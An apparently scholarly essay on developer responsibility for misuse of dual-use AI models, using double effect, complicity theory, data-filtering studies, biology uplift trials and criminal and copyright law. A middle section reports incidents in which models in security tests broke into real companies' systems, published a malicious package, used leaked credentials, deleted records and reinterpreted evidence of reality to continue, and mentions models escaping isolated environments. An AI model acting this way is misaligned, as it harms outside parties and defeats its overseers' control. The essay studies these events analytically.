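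Miller's second assumption is more favourable to developers, since the great majority of their users mean no harm. His principle therefore applies most clearly when a developer has reason to suspect a user, or when a skill is so dangerous that a few bad users could do great harm with it.

### Sharing the wrongdoer's aim

Catholic moral theologians worked out a separate theory about helping wrongdoers. *Avoiding illicit connection with evil* (Flannery, 2021) starts its history of the theory with Pope Innocent XI and the eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori. In 1679 Innocent condemned the excuse of the servant who held the ladder for his criminal master, an excuse Elizabeth Anscombe also attacked.

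The theory distinguishes formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, from material cooperation, in which he helps without sharing it. Homiletic & Pastoral Review's *Avoiding Cooperation with Evil* explains that formal cooperation is always wrong, while material cooperation may be wrong if the helper lacks a sufficient reason. Elm, the imaginary company that hopes thefts will bring in customers for its security products, cooperates formally with the thieves. Elm therefore could not defend itself by citing the good its model does for programmers. Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (2012) points out that the doctrine of double effect applies only to acts that are good or neutral in themselves, which formal cooperation is not.

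A helper can cooperate formally without wanting the final harm. *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil* (Watt, 2021) counts as formal cooperation some cases where the helper intends only that someone make wrongful preparations for a later wrong. Suppose a company courts a ransomware gang as a customer because the gang will pay for a lot of computing time. The company needs the gang to write malicious software, since that is the work it bills for, but it does not need the gang to use it. On Watt's account this is formal cooperation, even though the company does not intend anyone to lose money to the gang.

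Most developers cooperate with misusers only materially. But the theologian Germain Grisez warned in *Christian Moral Principles* that material cooperation does not excuse a person from responsibility, "perhaps grave responsibility", for what he helps to bring about. In *Living a Christian Life* he explained that the helper accepts two side effects, his own contribution to the wrongdoing and the harm it does. So even within the tradition that produced the doctrine of double effect, a helper may have acted wrongly although someone else did the harm.

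### How close and how necessary the help is

Whether a helper's reason is good enough depends partly on how close he is to the wrong. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre gives the example of a company that supplies instruments to a large hospital, knowing that staff will use them both in legitimate procedures and in ones the Centre considers immoral. The more the supplier contributes to the wrongdoing, the better its reason has to be. Theologians call help immediate if the helper takes part in the wrongful act itself, and mediate if he only supplies something for it. Mediate help may be proximate or remote.

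The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life applied these grades to vaccines made with cells that originally came from aborted foetuses. According to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Issues Guidelines on Use of Abortion-Derived Vaccines*, the Academy judged that doctors and parents who had no alternative vaccine cooperated only very remotely in the abortions. It was harsher on companies that neither denounced the abortions nor looked for another way to make the vaccines. The Academy graded people partly by what else they could have done, which is also a reasonable way to grade developers, whatever one thinks of its view of abortion.

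It also matters how much the help was needed, since a helper contributes less to a wrong that the wrongdoer could easily have done alone. *Conscientious Objection* discusses a similar idea in Jewish law, which has a biblical ban on placing a stumbling block before the blind and a wider rabbinic ban on assisting a transgressor. If the transgressor could act without help, many authorities hold that help is forbidden only if he directly requests it and receives it at the moment of the transgression. Some developers would say that criminals could always use a rival's model, but that claim belongs in the weighing of benefits and harms.

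Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin give a secular account that also treats complicity as a matter of degree. As *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* summarises it, people can be complicit in a wrong by knowingly and willingly contributing to it, whatever their purpose. How complicit they are depends on factors such as how central and close their contribution is, how much they know, and whether they can reverse it.

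A developer can change several of these factors by choosing how to release its model:

| Way of releasing the model | Closeness to a particular attack | Knowledge of the user | Power to withdraw help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release of the weights | Remote | Usually none | None over copies that others keep |
| Public access with safeguards | Close, since the model runs on the developer's computers | Some, from the account and its use | Can refuse requests and close accounts |
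| Access for vetted users | Close, often with looser safeguards | Considerable | Can end access |

If only closeness to the harm mattered, open release would be the least blameworthy of the three. The developer publishes the model's weights, and months later a stranger removes the safeguards and runs the model on his own machine. A company that runs the model itself helps during the attack and at the attacker's request, which is what those rabbinic authorities forbid.

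That ranking must be wrong, or at least incomplete. A developer that publishes its model's weights is remote from an attack because it has given up the power to prevent it. A company that runs the model itself is close to every attack, but it can also interrupt one, as Anthropic did in 2025. Closeness is a fair measure of responsibility for a supplier of hospital instruments, who never had any control over the operating theatre. For a developer, Lepora and Goodin's question about reversibility is more important, so openly releasing a model with a dangerous skill needs a stronger reason. One possible reason is that independent researchers can study the model, and such reasons are stronger when the skill is less dangerous.

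Giving dangerous capabilities only to vetted users is like giving guns to the police. Vetting greatly reduces the chance that a recipient will do harm, so Miller's second assumption usually fails. But a corrupt employee at an approved security firm would have a more capable tool than any member of the public, and the developer would have chosen to provide it. The developer therefore needs to keep checking approved users after giving them access.

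Misusers still deserve most of the blame in all three cases. People also commonly treat helpers more leniently than perpetrators. *Refusing to Treat Sexual Dysfunction in Sex Offenders* finds this leniency in medical ethics as usually understood, but accepts the argument that it goes too far. In any case, a thief can be fully to blame for a theft while the company that carelessly equipped him is also seriously at fault, because blame is not a fixed amount that they must divide between them. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed both the malicious user and the developer heavily for the same bank theft.

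### Break-ins without a misuser

Premise 3 assumes that somebody misused the model. In 2026 several models broke into real computer systems during security tests, although nobody had asked them to. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the company's first three cases in July. In September, after finding a fourth, Anthropic published a longer assessment of why the models behaved as they did.

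All four incidents occurred in "capture the flag" exercises that one outside partner had built around fictional targets. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list the systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released versions.

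Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python code, and expected its fictional target to install it. To register, the model tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. Fifteen outside systems, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software, installed the package. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

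The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed this was allowed because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model convinced itself that it was inside a copy of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised it was not. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

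In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept calling the internet a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real only about 1% of the time. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it had been reckless.

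A further experiment supports the charge of recklessness. The researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it kept acting outside the exercise about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a message explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models had done and no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise.

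The partner that built the exercises is a possible but weak candidate for the "someone else" in premise 3, because it did not misuse the model, and an open connection is more like an accident than a crime. Uniacke notes that if her pedestrian is jostled by accident, perhaps because the pavement is crowded, we may treat the jostling as part of the circumstances in which the driver swerved, whereas a malicious shove might count as the main cause of the collision. The misconfiguration is like the accidental jostling. It helps to explain how the models reached real companies, but Anthropic is still answerable for running them there.

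The model itself is the other candidate for who did the harm, but Premise 3 does not help Anthropic here. If Mythos 5 is an agent that made its own choice, Uniacke's two conditions apply to Anthropic, which gave the model the skill and an opportunity to use it. If the model is only a tool, Anthropic's own equipment did the damage, as the driver's car does in the original story.

Anthropic can still rely on the other premises. Nothing suggests that it wanted its models to attack real companies, although it did want them to attack something, because the exercise tested hacking. It is less clear what Anthropic should have foreseen. It had already reported milder recklessness, such as Claude Mythos Preview searching a computer's running processes for other people's login details. But its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and none had combined a hacking exercise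 that looked partly real with a task that had no permitted solution.

The record on due care is less favourable. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. It also found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. A company can reasonably switch such safeguards off to measure a model's skill, but if it then tells the model to attack, it has to make sure that the model cannot reach anybody real. Checking the connection would have been a small burden compared with the damage that a reckless model could do.

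Cutting off a model's internet connection may not always be enough. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online. Because the institute set the test conditions, Anthropic can fairly say that the two organisations share responsibility. But the institute was not misusing the model, and what it could foresee depended partly on what Anthropic had told it about the model's behaviour.

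Developers now know much more about this danger. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. They always said first that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the rate might be lower in a real environment. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. If a customer gave a model a lawful task and it broke into another company's systems to finish the job, the developer would have no criminal to blame. After the events of 2026, the developer also could not claim that it had never considered the possibility.

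## Whether the good outweighs the danger and the danger could be reduced

A developer that foresaw a harm still has to justify taking the risk, no matter who or what does the harm. The justification in Premise 4 of the foresight defence is that the good was proportionate to the foreseen harm and that the developer took due care. A developer can establish proportionality without having taken due care. For example, a hospital may be justified in using a hazardous X-ray machine because it saves many patients, but if it doesn't install a cheap lead screen, it hasn't taken due care.

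### Proportion

An act can be proportionate without being the best one available. Suzanne Uniacke points out in Rappert and Selgelid's volume that the fourth condition of double effect helps to settle whether an act is permissible, not whether the agent ought to do it all things considered. She thinks people who discuss dual-use research often miss this and ask only whether the total benefits exceed the total risks.

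Even the narrower question requires a way to compare very different goods and harms. Thomas Douglas, in the same volume, suggests quality-adjusted life-years, which count the years people live and give less weight to years in poor health. This measure would work fairly well for comparing the benefits of a new vaccine with the harm of an outbreak, but it would leave out the privacy people lose when governments tighten security after an attack. Douglas would therefore treat the result as an imperfect guide that other considerations can sometimes override.

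Benefits and risks are even harder to compare for a general model. One release may help millions of programmers a little and a few drug designers a great deal, while slightly raising the chance of a disaster that nobody can estimate well. A developer can't honestly claim to have calculated that the benefits are 1.3 times the risks, but it can say whether the benefits would still outweigh the harm if the harm were ten times its estimate. If they wouldn't, the developer has only a weak case that the good outweighs the danger.

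### Walzer's second intention

Michael Walzer thought that proportionality was too weak a limit on soldiers, since a commander can nearly always say that the target was important. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a soldier who foresees civilian deaths must intend both to hit the military target and to reduce the foreseen harm as far as he can, accepting risk to himself.

One of Walzer's examples is a Second World War raid on Vemork, in occupied Norway, where the Germans were producing heavy water for atomic research. British and Norwegian planners sent commandos instead of bombers because bombs were more likely to kill civilians. The first attempt failed and 34 men died, but a second succeeded without casualties. Walzer set the limit on the risk soldiers must accept roughly where any further risk would doom the mission or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

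A company must do more than regret the harm to meet this demand. If it really intends to make its model less dangerous, Michael Bratman's marks of intention should apply to that aim too. The company will assign people to it, turn down plans that conflict with it and try something else when the first measure fails. Anthropic's attempts to hold back the hacking skills of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 are some evidence of such an intention. Precautions usually require a developer to spend money or time, or to accept a slightly worse model. These sacrifices are much smaller than those the commandos made, so a developer should find it harder to argue that it has reached Walzer's limit.

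### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model

How much care a developer owes depends on which precautions work. Two studies from August 2025 tested an obvious one, removing hazardous material from the training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons. A program searched every document for a list of suspicious terms, and about 92% of the documents passed. The strictest filter discarded the rest. A milder filter, used only in the last stage of training, discarded about half as many, because a second program checked whether each suspicious document was really hazardous. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

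The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer to a question separately. The filters worked less well on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but such questions are a poor test of knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original version of this test, compared with 25% for guessing. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated skills.

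Those results are encouraging, but the questions covered harmless facts that stood in for dangerous ones, and the models were weak by the standards of the time. A filtered model could still use hazardous information if someone gave it that information. Teaching the filtered models false biology did not help.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered out information about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. A small model scored each document for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded every document that scored above a threshold. They trained pairs of models, one with the filter and one without, on the same number of examples. The filter lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter reduced the model's lead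 over guessing by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8.

At that threshold, Anthropic found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics or ordinary science. Stricter thresholds mainly damaged chemistry and biology, as one would expect if the dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from the rest. The experiment is less informative than the one-third reduction suggests, because the unfiltered model had so little knowledge of weapons to begin with. It also shows that a developer has to test its filter on a real model. When the researchers added a second classifier, the best at sorting artificial documents, the resulting filter slightly increased the model's hazardous knowledge.

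Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that large companies could certainly filter their training data in this way but were "incredibly secretive" about how they trained their models. OpenAI did say it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of the model whose weights it published that month.

### Larger models and determined attackers

So far, filtering training data seems to work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that the model would not lose a page of useful text because of one medical sentence. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an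 unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. Filtering made the model slightly worse at biology but no worse at other non-medical subjects.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. They also found a way to reduce the loss to legitimate users. Their model has small additional modules, each containing most of the model's knowledge of one sensitive subject, such as virology. The developer trains the model only once, and can then switch a module off for the public and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. If this works at the scale of commercial models, developers will no longer be able to say that removing the danger would deprive researchers of knowledge they need.

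The weak point of filtering is that people who have a model's weights can train it further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filters held up through 10,000 steps of such retraining, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for that much retraining would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that the computing was cheap, and thought that obtaining good data might be the bigger obstacle. The harmless research data and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

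Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn the patterns in proteins. The models, especially the larger ones, became worse at tasks involving viruses, while their other skills barely changed. Most of the effect was in one family of viruses. Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance and cost only about $80 even for the largest model.

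*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) describes a method that makes filtering harder to undo. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data and also used some of them, at intervals during training, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Undoing this in a model of about a billion parameters took 20 times as much medical text as undoing a filter alone. In their smallest model it took three times as much, so the method seems to work better in larger models. But even the 20-fold increase brought the total to only about 2 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of the model's training data. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology.

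How a developer should act on these results depends on how it releases its model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can prevent strangers from retraining it, so filtering adds a useful second layer of protection at little expense. For a company that publishes the weights, filtering delays misuse and perhaps stops people who lack data or skill, but the company can't claim that filtering has removed the danger.

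Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that developers shouldn't remove hazardous knowledge at all, because it shares too many words and ideas with harmless knowledge. They mark hazardous sentences with a special symbol during training and teach the model to refuse hazardous questions unless the symbol is present. They found that the model refused more selectively when it knew more about the hazardous subject. Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions without refusing harmless ones, but removing whole documents made it harder. With marking, however, the model still learns the hazardous answers, and Chen and colleagues warn that users may be able to extract what a model has learned in this way.

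*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that the same filters can also suppress any information someone considers unwanted. A government could use them to remove knowledge of a massacre from a model. This risk is a good reason for developers to publish which subjects they filter, but it does little to justify leaving weapons manuals unfiltered.

Filtering has not been shown to work for every dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking and persuasion draw on skills that a model learns from ordinary code and conversation. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their subjects, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers about it, not whether the model could break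 into computer systems.

For those skills, a developer has to rely more on precautions at release. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, check what users ask and what the model answers, look for suspicious patterns of use, and give the riskiest functions only to people it has vetted. None of these is reliable by itself, so careful developers combine several. A system that blocks attackers will sometimes also block a nurse or a security engineer. Walzer's second intention requires a developer to accept that some honest users will be blocked, and to keep improving the system so that fewer are.

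### How much a model adds to the danger

The best direct evidence on how much AI helps beginners in biology is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

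Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all this evidence, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

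So few people finished that this trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, which makes it weak evidence for a developer claiming that its model adds little danger. Even a moderate effect matters when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that beginners have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an outbreak that kills a million people, which is an expected 1,000 deaths a year. If the trial's estimate applied to the whole attack, AI would add 400 expected deaths a year. The range around that estimate runs from 1,620 additional deaths to 260 fewer, since bad advice could hold the beginners back.

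The trial is even less informative about later models. It ended in August 2025, and the AI group did not do better partly because the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Better models should make fewer such mistakes. By July 2026 Anthropic was treating Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic training, although that was a cautious judgement and not a measurement like the trial's.

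Users may also learn to get more out of the models. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners without it on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the models often did better alone than with the beginners' help. These problems involved no laboratory work, so the results are compatible with those of the laboratory trial. Poor manual technique and contaminated samples may remain an obstacle long after the models' advice has become excellent. To find out, a developer or a government would have to repeat the laboratory trial with current models, and preferably include some trained biologists as well, since a trial of beginners provides little evidence about them.

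### What happens if unintended harm counts for less

Douglas suggests that one could use premise 2's discount for unintended harm in the weighing that premise 4 requires, but the discount also makes precautions look less worthwhile.

Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 100 and carries a 5% risk of a harm of 1,000. A filter would reduce the benefit by 5 and cut the risk to 1%. If *w* is the weight on unintended harm, then:

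- without the filter, the model is worth 100 − *w* × 0.05 × 1,000 = 100 − 50*w*;
- with the filter, it is worth 95 − *w* × 0.01 × 1,000 = 95 − 10*w*.

| Weight on unintended harm | Without the filter | With the filter | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 85 | Filter |
| 1/2 | 75 | 90 | Filter |
| 1/8 | 93.75 | 93.75 | Equal |
| 1/10 | 95 | 94 | No filter |

If unintended harm counts in full, the filter is clearly worth having, but if it counts for only a tenth as much, the developer should leave the filter out and accept five times the risk. The two options are equal when *w*, the weight given to unintended harm, is one eighth, because the discounted harm prevented, 40*w*, then equals the filter's downside of 5. A heavy discount for lack of intention therefore cancels the duty of care that the doctrine of double effect itself imposes.

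A mild discount has the same effect when a precaution removes more of the benefit, so it would not be enough for a supporter of premise 2 to reply that nobody would discount deaths by nine tenths. If the filter reduced the benefit by 25 instead of 5, using it would still be better at full weight, by 65 to 50, but worse at half weight, by 70 to 75.

Douglas mentions an adjustment in the other direction. If people tend to underestimate the chance of extreme disasters, we could give the worst outcomes extra weight to compensate. Doubling the harm in the first example would raise its weight from one tenth to one fifth and put the filter ahead, 93 to 90. But the underlying problem would remain, because a slightly heavier discount would cancel the correction.

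A better solution is for the developer to count foreseen harm in full when choosing *how* to build and release the model, and to apply the discount only when deciding *whether* to release the most careful version it can reasonably make. Suppose the filtered model still carried a 1% risk of a much larger harm, 12,000. The expected harm would be 120 against a benefit of 95, so at full weight the developer should not release the model. At half weight the harm would count as 60, so the developer could release it.

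This fits the reason for having the doctrine. The doctrine is lenient about harm that comes with an important good, but harm that the agent could easily have prevented does not have to come with the good. In Aquinas's example, a defender may kill to save his own life, but not if a push would have been enough. Whether even this limited leniency is right depends on the dispute about premise 2.

### "Somebody else would build it anyway"

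Developers often say that if they don't build a dangerous model, a rival will. On this argument, a developer's decision makes little difference to the harm, so the developer may as well build the model.

The argument that rivals would cause the harm anyway doesn't make the harm more proportionate to the benefit, because rivals would supply the benefit too. In the example without the filter, suppose rivals would soon provide four fifths of both the benefit of 100 and the expected harm of 50. The developer would then add 20 of benefit and 10 of harm, the same two-to-one ratio as before. It would be inconsistent for a company to count all the good its model does but only a fifth of the harm.

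The argument is stronger as an excuse for taking less care. A filter prevents less harm if attackers can switch to an unfiltered rival. In the example, it prevents 40 units of harm if no attackers switch, 10 if three quarters switch and 4 if nine tenths switch. The filter costs 5, so it isn't worth having if nine tenths switch, even when harm is given full weight.

However, if ten developers each decide that their own restraint would be useless, none of them will use a filter, and each can point to the other nine as justification. Fishermen exhaust a shared fishery in the same way. A developer that sincerely believes its own restraint would be useless has a reason to support a rule that also binds its rivals, and opposing such a rule would cast doubt on its sincerity.

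The excuse that rivals will catch up is also weakest when a capability is new and most frightening, because no substitute exists yet. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put the usual gap between the best closed models and models with published weights at six to twelve months. A delay of that length is valuable. While few others had anything like Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let selected partners use it to repair important software. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, attackers would have had access to it during the same months.

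A getaway driver is still to blame for helping a gang even if it had another driver waiting. The replacement may mean that his refusal would have made less difference, but he still has to answer to the victims for his own part in the crime.

A more appealing version of the argument is that it is better for a careful company to build the model than for a reckless one to build it. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised this issue in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. Williams thought that a utilitarian would tell George to take the job, and that this ignored how central George's objection was to who he was.

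A company has less claim than George to that kind of integrity, so the argument may be stronger for developers. But it works only if the careful company displaces the reckless one, instead of adding another dangerous model and speeding up its rivals. The company must also be more careful than the one it displaces, which depends on its filters, tests and safeguards. A developer therefore can't use this argument to make up for a lack of due care.

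### Who gains and who is at risk

Comparing total benefit with total harm can also obscure who is harmed. When Uniacke's driver swerves, the children benefit and the pedestrian is hurt, but the driver has only seconds to decide and makes no money from the choice. A developer has months to decide, and the people who profit from its model may be quite different from the people attackers choose as victims.

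Suppose the company receives 30 of the benefit of 100, its customers receive 65 and the people at risk receive 5. All of the expected harm of 50 falls on the people at risk. Release still has a net benefit of 50, but the people at risk lose 45, and the company could not fully compensate them even with all 30 of its share. If the company installs the filter, and it and its customers bear the cost, the expected harm falls to 10 and the people at risk lose only 5. The company could compensate them for that and still make a good profit.

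So the filter that raises the total from 50 to 85 also makes the distribution much fairer, which is an independent reason for Walzer's rule that agents should bear the burdens of care themselves. Douglas notes that many philosophers care about how well-being is distributed as well as its total. For them, a developer could fail to show proportionality even if its totals were correct.

In practice, the people who benefit from a model and the people it endangers partly overlap. A patient whose records a thief steals may also take a drug that AI helped to design, and an epidemic would threaten the AI company's own staff. The groups overlap least for hacking, where a small clinic with old software may gain almost nothing from a new model and become much easier to attack.

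Gould, in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, holds that the doctrine is too permissive about foreseen harm and that even permissible injuries call for reparation. If he is right, a developer that satisfies premise 4 may still owe something to the people its model harms. Setting money aside for them in advance would be one way to show the second intention that Walzer asks for. But no fund could compensate people who died in an epidemic, so for the worst harms developers have to rely almost entirely on prevention.

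The developer also has a stake in whether the good is judged to outweigh the danger. Douglas warns that people tend to exaggerate outcomes that mainly affect themselves and to be insensitive to the size of harms that affect large numbers of others. Both errors would favour release. He leaves open whether experts or a political body should do this weighing. Either would be more credible than the company that stands to earn the 30, provided the company shared its test results with them and disclosed what it had removed from the training data.

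## How the law separates aim, knowledge and carelessness

How much a developer's aims matter in law depends on the kind of case. A prosecutor may have to prove that a defendant meant to cause harm, but someone hurt by a badly designed product can often win without proving anything about the maker's aims.

### Grades of fault in criminal law

The *Model Penal Code* distinguishes four states of mind. The American Law Institute published it in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes, and many US states have drawn on it. The table shows how each state of mind applies to a developer when thieves use its model to steal a clinic's patient records.

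| Grade | The defendant's attitude to the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is his conscious object | Elm releases its model hoping for thefts |
| Knowledge | He is aware that it is practically certain | A company releases its model sure that thefts will follow |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Gorse reads a forecast that thefts are likely and does not care |
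| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk | A company never considers whether its model could help thieves |

Premise 2 of the foresight defence needs a difference between purpose and the other grades. The Code's law of homicide treats purpose and knowledge alike, since killing someone either purposely or knowingly is murder. A reckless killing is usually manslaughter, and a negligent one is a lesser crime still. Showing that he did not aim at the death therefore helps a killer a good deal if he only took a risk, but not if he was practically certain of the death. If a statute does not specify a state of mind, recklessness is enough.

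Recklessness and negligence both require an unjustifiable risk and a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Their definitions therefore include something like premise 4. A developer that took good precautions and was pursuing a large benefit is not reckless, even if it saw the danger clearly. The Code's definition of knowledge does not require the risk to be unjustifiable, so a developer that was practically certain of a harm would need a separate defence of justification.

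Aim matters most when somebody else commits the crime. The Code requires an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. A company is therefore not an accomplice if it knows thieves will use its model but does not want them to.

English law goes further towards treating foresight as intention. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury, and the prosecution accepted that he had wanted neither. The trial judge told the jury that they could find the intention if the defendant had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. If a defendant may not have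 wanted the result, a jury may find that he intended it only if it was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he realised this.

Lord Steyn, who gave the leading speech, also said that a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result". If so, the tactical bomber intends the deaths he is sure his bombs will cause, which the doctrine of double effect denies. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal read the rule more cautiously, as a rule of evidence under which a jury may, but need not, infer intention from such foresight. Lord Steyn was discussing only murder, and warned that "intent" might not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law.

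He accepted that his test would let some dangerous people escape a murder conviction. For example, a terrorist's bomb may kill a member of the bomb disposal team even though the terrorist did not foresee that death as virtually certain. Developers are usually much less than virtually certain of any particular death.

They may still be very sure that some harm will occur. In the earlier example, a company with 100 million users should expect two thefts. With a billion users it should expect 20, and the chance that none occurs is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. Read literally, the Code's definition of knowledge covers this company, but it would also cover every large manufacturer of cars or kitchen knives. In civil cases about companies that supply wrongdoers, the US Supreme Court has avoided a similar result by asking what the supplier knew about particular wrongs.

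### Supplying tools to people who break the law

Copyright law has some of the clearest American rulings on companies that sell a useful product knowing that some customers will misuse it. Copyright owners sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy and sell television programmes. The Supreme Court found for Sony in 1984 because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. In *Grokster* (2005), the Court held that a jury could find two file-sharing companies liable because they had promoted their software as a tool for infringing copyright.

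In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether knowledge is enough to make a company liable without such promotion. Cox provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. According to the music companies, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

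The Court found for Cox in March 2026. It held that the provider of a service is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can show that intention in only two ways:

1. the provider induced the infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts; or
2. the provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

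A company is therefore not liable merely because it knows that some customers will infringe and does too little to stop them. The law professor Ochoa (2026) observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected an older test, under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

This nearly makes premise 1 a complete defence. But it is an odd test of intention, because it excludes any intention that does not appear in what the company promotes or sells. If the same rule applied to hacking, Elm could privately hope for thefts and still escape liability, provided it never encouraged them. Cedar, which deliberately trains its model to write exploits, could also escape liability, because security firms use exploits lawfully. A general model has so many lawful uses that nobody could show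 its developer had tailored it to crime.

All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, disagreed that only two kinds of proof should count. She would also have considered the common law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intention from knowledge. If you give someone a gun knowing for certain that he will shoot somebody with it, a court may find that you intended to help him, even if you did not want anyone shot.

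But the knowledge must be specific. Sotomayor cited a 2025 case in which Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that had reached drug cartels. The manufacturers surely knew that some dealers were selling guns illegally, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which ones. Cox knew which connections people had used to infringe, but it likewise did not know who in a household or hospital had used them.

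A developer that runs its model on its own computers often knows more than Cox did, because it can see both the account and the request. If its staff read a user's plan for an attack and leave the account open, the developer resembles the person who hands over the gun. Under the majority's rule, even that knowledge would not matter in a copyright case. Sotomayor complained that an internet provider could now safely serve a customer who said a competing provider had cut him off for years of piracy.

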